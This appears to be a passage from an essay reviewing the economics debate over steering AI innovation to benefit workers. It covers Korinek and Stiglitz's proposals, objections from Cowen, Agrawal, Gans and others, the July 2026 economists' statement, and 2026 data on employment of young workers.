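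The clearest attempt to put steering into practice came from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Katya Klinova, who worked there, and Korinek wrote *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), a guide for AI developers with no training in economics. *AI and Shared Prosperity* cites the 2020 steering draft and Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Wrong Kind of AI?* as sources for the idea of steering AI to benefit workers. The Partnership's Shared Prosperity Initiative funded Korinek's part in the work, and the Partnership published its own research agenda on the subject that year.

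Klinova and Korinek object to the common view that developers may disrupt labor markets as they like while workers retrain and taxpayers pay for the safety net. They compare lost livelihoods to pollution, a harm that companies impose on others without paying for it. They argue that a company has a duty to limit its emissions even without a carbon tax, and that AI developers have a similar duty toward workers.

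They give developers seven questions to ask about a new system:

1. Which workers will it displace, and where do they live?
2. For which workers will it create jobs?
3. Will lower prices or better quality increase sales enough to require more staff?
4. What will happen to suppliers?
5. Will competitors have to cut jobs?
6. Which businesses that depend on the old way of doing things will suffer?
7. How will wages change once displaced workers look for other jobs?

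The answers are mostly discouraging for customer service chatbots, which displace workers in countries such as the United States, India and the Philippines and create fewer jobs, most of which require a degree. They are somewhat better for self-driving grocery vans, because displaced drivers could pack orders in the stores and households that now do their own shopping might start ordering deliveries. Klinova and Korinek predict the direction of each effect but do not try to measure its size.

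They also give developers the steering paper's warning about products that "augment" workers. If an AI tool raises output per worker by 10 percent, a company needs about 9 percent fewer workers unless lower prices increase sales enough.

Korinek discusses steering less in some of his later work. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) thanks Stiglitz for comments and cites their joint work for the view that economists can help shape the direction of AI. But most of the paper discusses how to prepare for a world in which machines can do all human work. He uses the same equation as in 2017 and proposes giving displaced workers "a small sliver" of the rapidly growing output.

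Economists outside this circle have so far drawn more on the 2019 chapter and its ideas about taxes. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite the chapter for the possibility that AI will transform the economy and for its proposals to tax land and carbon. They review taxes on capital, computing power, robots and consumption, among others, as well as basic income and a scheme to give everyone a share of capital income. They do not review steering innovation to raise the demand for labor. They favor spreading the income from capital widely, since they expect capital's share of income to approach 100 percent if AI can do every essential task.

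Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, list the chapter among works that focus mainly on taxing or regulating technology, a loose description given how much attention it pays to compensation. They look instead for ways to redistribute income without slowing AI adoption. In their model, the wages of people who build AI rise faster than output, while the wages of people AI can replace fall. A tax on the AI builders can fully compensate the workers whose wages fall. If the goal is only to keep those workers as well off as before, the tax rate rises at first and then falls, because AI builders become so rich that a smaller share of their pay is enough. If everyone is to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

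Jackson and Kanik do not refute the case for steering innovation. They assume that people work the same amount however heavily the government taxes their wages, so transfers waste nothing. In the Korinek–Stiglitz framework, a planner who could make such transfers would not steer either.

### The July 2026 statement

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, issued a joint statement on AI's transformation of the economy. They called for institutions and incentives to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Stiglitz signed the statement, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* and Guggenheim in *AI & Tech Brief*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), names four organizers: Korinek,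 "currently on leave at Anthropic", and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham.

The statement's wording is close to that of the steering paper, and Korinek's role gave him an obvious way to bring his ideas into it. But several of the others involved had reached similar views independently. Acemoglu, who also signed, has argued for years that companies develop too much of the wrong kind of AI, and he welcomed the statement as a call to "redirect AI". In 2017, before the first steering draft, Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell wrote about technologies that complement workers. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) traces the economics of augmenting workers to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell and to Acemoglu and Restrepo, and does not mention Korinek and Stiglitz in that discussion.

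The Decoder points out that the statement proposes no specific policies. An economist who opposes any tax on labor-saving technology could therefore sign it as readily as Stiglitz did.

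## Objections from more optimistic economists

Korinek and Stiglitz base their case on four premises: AI mostly replaces labor, lost wages fairly measure the harm, governments can redistribute the gains, and somebody can choose a better direction for technology. More optimistic economists have questioned each premise, but usually in response to other people's work. The main exception is Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who was Korinek and Stiglitz's discussant in Toronto.

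### When automating one job opens another

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb edited the book that included Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter, and Agrawal later helped organize the July 2026 statement. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *Do we want less automation?* (2023) that automating some tasks can augment labor elsewhere. They present a model and examples in *The Turing Transformation* (2023), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution.

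They object by name to Acemoglu, Brynjolfsson and the journalist John Markoff, who want AI researchers to aim less at matching human performance, but not to Korinek and Stiglitz. In his slides, *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Goldfarb lists the same people and adds Acemoglu's coauthor Simon Johnson. He also quotes Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter, but on keeping scarce resources in human hands.

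In the model, a job combines a task that needs a rare skill with one that anybody can do. London taxi drivers, for instance, spent three or four years memorizing the city's streets, and they also had to drive. Without AI, companies hire only skilled people, who do both tasks. If AI takes over the skilled task, anyone can compete to do the other one.

Suppose there is one skilled worker for every two unskilled workers, and each works two hours. A skilled worker produces 1.00 and earns all of it because skilled workers are scarce. Unskilled workers earn 0.40 elsewhere. With AI, each worker spends both hours on the easy task. Splitting the job wastes 40 percent of potential output, and the AI costs 0.30 per unit produced, which leaves 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84 per worker.

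| Earnings | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Each unskilled worker | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| All three together | 1.80 | 2.52 |

The result depends on the skill requirement having shut out many people. In Acemoglu's earlier version of the model, every worker is skilled, so adopting the same AI would cut everyone's pay from 1.00 to 0.84. The result also depends on who keeps the gain. The table assumes that the whole industry switches and that workers receive whatever remains after paying for the AI. If the AI's owner could charge 0.67 instead of 0.30, unskilled workers' pay would fall back to 0.40. Agrawal and his coauthors call it an open question whether AI companies will have that much market power. Korinek and Stiglitz would count the owner's profit among the innovators' rents that they want to tax.

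Both sides use taxis as an example. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, according to the Brookings brief, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone. Agrawal and his coauthors acknowledge that taxi drivers' wages have fallen but emphasize the new drivers, while Korinek and Stiglitz emphasize the lower earnings. Both can be right, since more people can work in an industry while earning less per hour. But the new drivers benefit only as long as cars need drivers, and worker-replacing progress would end that need.

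The objection weakens the steering proposal less than one might expect. Agrawal and his coauthors suggest that engineers look for very highly paid skills and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. An AI system that diagnoses illness might lower the pay of the 760,000 American physicians and surgeons, whose median income exceeds $200,000, and raise the pay of three million registered nurses. Korinek and Stiglitz's tax formula could well favor such a system, because the formula depends on whose earnings rise and fall, not on whether the engineers set out to replace anyone. The objection applies more strongly to Brynjolfsson, because he wants new technical benchmarks for systems that exceed what humans could do alone.

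### Stiglitz's short run and long run

Stiglitz has himself described a future in which AI mostly assists people. *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI 'reallocation' era arrives* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a *Fortune* interview in which he predicted a painful transition first. He thinks AI investment is a bubble, partly because competition could drive profits to zero even if the technology works. The bubble could burst while AI is displacing workers in routine office jobs, and he sees no retraining programs on the scale needed. He again compares the situation to the farm crisis of the Depression, which he says was resolved only when the government mobilized for the Second World War.

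After that, he expects "intelligence assisting" technology. AI may help teachers plan lessons, but it won't replace them, because students still seem to need human contact. A plumber could enter the symptoms and learn that a pipe has probably broken inside the wall, "but you still would need the plumber".

This is more hopeful than the 2017 paper, which predicted that AI would replace labor across the whole economy. But Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz had already written in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that intelligence-assisting devices could conceivably benefit workers, though they thought AI was likely to be labor-saving. In the same month as the interview, Stiglitz and Korinek released a version of their steering paper that considers what to do when labor has lost most of its value. He seems to have changed his emphasis, and he didn't estimate how long the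 transition would take.

Stiglitz's example of the plumber also illustrates the argument of Agrawal and his coauthors. If finding the fault is the rare skill, AI that finds it lets less experienced people do the repair. Customers would gain, and the newcomers might too, but experienced plumbers could lose.

Some economists doubt that the transition has to be so painful. *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (2026), a Project Syndicate op-ed from the same month, argues that most advanced economies are well equipped to absorb the shock. Its general subject is how much productivity growth a society should want.

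### Cheaper goods and scarce housing

The published version of Cowen's conference comment, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), does not mention Korinek and Stiglitz, so it reads as a criticism of the whole literature. Cowen complains that most analyses of automation look at production and neglect what people buy. Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so AI could make education and manufactured goods much cheaper. Someone who loses a job to a robot would recover part of the loss through lower prices. Africans, for example, gained from cheap mobile phones without losing jobs to automated phone factories, because few of those factories were in Africa. Cowen adds that prices may fall less if AI needs costly hardware.

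Korinek and Stiglitz's basic model already accounts for a general fall in prices, because it has only one good and measures wages in units of that good. If pay falls by 10 percent and all prices fall by 15 percent, workers can buy about 6 percent more, which counts as a raise in the model. Cowen's point matters more when some prices fall and others rise.

Higher housing costs can offset some of the savings from goods that AI makes cheaper. Suppose a worker spends 60 percent of her pay on such goods and 40 percent on rent. If the goods become 30 percent cheaper and her rent rises by 20 percent, her usual purchases cost 10 percent less, and a 10 percent pay cut cancels the benefit. Korinek and Stiglitz had already warned about scarce housing, and their 2025 steering rule favors innovations that lower the price of what poorer households buy.

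Cowen also thinks that if robots can build more robots, scarce energy and possibly land will limit production. Goods might become so cheap that owning a little capital or land would be enough to live on, and he suggests giving everyone land, a grant at birth or shares in a national investment fund. Korinek and Stiglitz would tax landowners and pay workers. Both approaches would give some of the income from scarce land to people whose labor had lost value.

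*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes a blunter objection, aimed at a report favoring AI that collaborates with workers. The report raises the concern that robots could devalue cable installers' expertise. ITIF replies that technology adoption has to be judged by its effect on society, not on one company or worker. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider society as a whole and agree that technology can increase its output, but they object that the winners may never compensate workers like the cable installers.

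### Qatar, Brunei and the politics of transfers

Cowen asks what politics would look like if a government redistributed nearly everything its economy produced. He points to Qatar and Brunei, where citizens receive a lot of money from the state and foreigners do much of the work, as robots might elsewhere. Both are stable monarchies with no obvious movement toward democracy. Whoever controls the oil can buy off opponents, and the middle class is politically weak. He does not think Norway is a good guide, because without oil it would still be about as rich as Sweden or Denmark.

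Two small monarchies are weak evidence for what would happen in a large democracy. Their rulers controlled the oil before a strong middle class could develop, while voters in most rich countries already have parties, courts and unions. But those institutions may depend on people's work more than they appear to. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) write in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that the Industrial Revolution increased workers' political power by making their labor more valuable, and that labor-saving progress could reverse this. If so, workers could lose the power to defend transfers at the same time as they come to need them.

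Money may not be enough. Cowen doubts that people in Qatar and Brunei are fulfilled, even though their incomes are high, and he thinks governments may have to redistribute status as well as money, which is harder than sending checks. The state could create jobs, but they will bring low status if everyone can see that the work is unnecessary.

Korinek and Stiglitz partly agree, since their reasons for steering in 2020 included the political fragility of transfers and the meaning of work. Cowen's comparison is therefore more of a problem for their later proposals, in which redistribution takes over once labor is worth little. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a recent essay in which the economic adviser Gene Sperling takes a similar line to the 2020 draft. He would spend the revenue from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, where there are unmet needs,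 and rely less on cash payments. Such jobs might avoid the low status that Cowen fears, since people would notice if nobody did them.

### Poorer countries

Cowen suspects that AI's largest effects on inequality will be between countries. Companies moved factories to poorer countries because wages were lower, but they have little reason to move a factory that employs hardly anyone. Africa might then never industrialize as Japan and South Korea did. And voters who support transfers to their fellow citizens are much less willing to send money abroad.

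Korinek and Stiglitz reached similar conclusions in their 2021 paper. AI may reduce the need for the cheap labor and natural resources that some poorer countries rely on for exports. Their export prices would then fall relative to their import prices. Suppose the world produces 100 and pays 20 to a country that exports minerals. If AI raises world output to 110 but cuts the minerals' share from 20 to 15 percent, the exporter receives 16.5 and everyone else gets 93.5, up from 80. A payment of 3.5 from everyone else would make up the exporter's loss, but no world government exists to collect it.

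This also weakens Cowen's point about cheap phones, because a country that earns less from exports has less money to buy them. It weakens the case for steering too, since rich countries mostly decide which technologies companies develop, and their governments put their own citizens first. Korinek and Stiglitz still see room for poorer countries to adapt technology so that it uses more labor, especially in farming and services. They recommend spending on schools and infrastructure, which creates jobs while improving skills and internet access. Internationally, they want a global minimum tax on capital, stronger competition policy, patent rules better suited to poorer countries, and rules that let countries tax digital companies on sales within their borders. They expect some countries, such as China, to benefit.

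### Choosing a direction in advance

Steering requires somebody to judge a technology, often before anyone knows what it will do. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a Twitter debate from that October in which Gans answered seven questions that Acemoglu posted. Acemoglu first asked whether the real danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", meaning systems that pursue badly specified goals. Gans describes his remedy as "walls on use", which would confine AI to safe domains, much as laboratories confine pathogens.

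Gans objects that this would slow discovery and leave experimentation to a few. He thinks that if governments had taken this approach from the start, most people would not know about AI. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies have learned to do with people and their flaws. He admits he is biased, because a very cautious regulator would surely block his own AI startup, All Day TA.

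He is criticizing Acemoglu, and their disagreement is about AI that misbehaves, so his objection applies only partly to taxes and subsidies. A tax, unlike a ban, still lets a company try a technology, but it can prevent a lot of experimentation. In the earlier robot example, a tax of one-eighth of a robot's cost more than halved the number of robots. With research subsidies, the difficulty is that officials have to guess which unfinished projects will help workers.

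Gans might accept Korinek and Stiglitz's idea of committing in advance to taxes or subsidies that depend on the results. Companies could then experiment freely while knowing what a harmful result would cost them. The drawback is that by the time the effects are clear, companies may have bought the machines and researchers may have built on the technology, which in Acemoglu's model makes a change of direction harder.

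Acemoglu's second question raises a problem for Korinek and Stiglitz that Gans's objection does not. He argues that if AI is as important as people say, democratic institutions should decide its direction, and that relying on experts could be dangerous. Korinek and Stiglitz's model gives the decision to a planner who knows how each technology affects everyone's income. An elected government would have to estimate those effects and then persuade voters to accept a tax based on the estimates.

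### The employment evidence in 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, divide them into five groups, and compare the groups' employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

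They find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Older workers show no comparable gap. Companies are hiring fewer young people for these jobs, rather than losing or dismissing more of them.

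The losses are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This gives some support to the distinction between automation and augmentation, which Agrawal and his coauthors call misleading. They also cited a call center where AI advice helped new and less productive staff most. In the ADP data on customer service representatives plotted by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the employment losses are among young workers. Both findings can be true, because a tool can make beginners better at their jobs while letting a company hire fewer of them.

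Brynjolfsson and his coauthors do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology companies or allow for interest rates and remote work, but comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduces the difference between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 9 percentage points. That adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, if AI is best at replacing what people learn in college. Or it may correct for something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

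Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic, and 13 points of the 30-point fall since then only reversed that boom. And ADP's clients are not typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Government records show a similar trend to ADP's. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell 12 percent over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cautions that some of these trends may predate ChatGPT, and cites another study, with data through 2024, that links exposure to AI with rising employment across whole sectors.

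A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research and policy groups, uses a simpler method. According to Irwin and Brown, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to weak hiring, not layoffs, but says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. If other factors lowered annual white-collar job growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point after 2019, they would account for the whole gap.

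Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) gathers predictions from 16 economists, including Acemoglu and Autor. According to Platformer, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth. These forecasts come from a small group and don't measure what AI has already done. A steady number of jobs also wouldn't refute Korinek and Stiglitz, because in their basic model everyone keeps working and wages fall.

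So far, base pay has changed little. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors find only small differences between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, although their data leave out bonuses and stock. If AI caused the hiring gap, the gap resembles the unemployment that Korinek and Stiglitz expect when wages are slow to fall.
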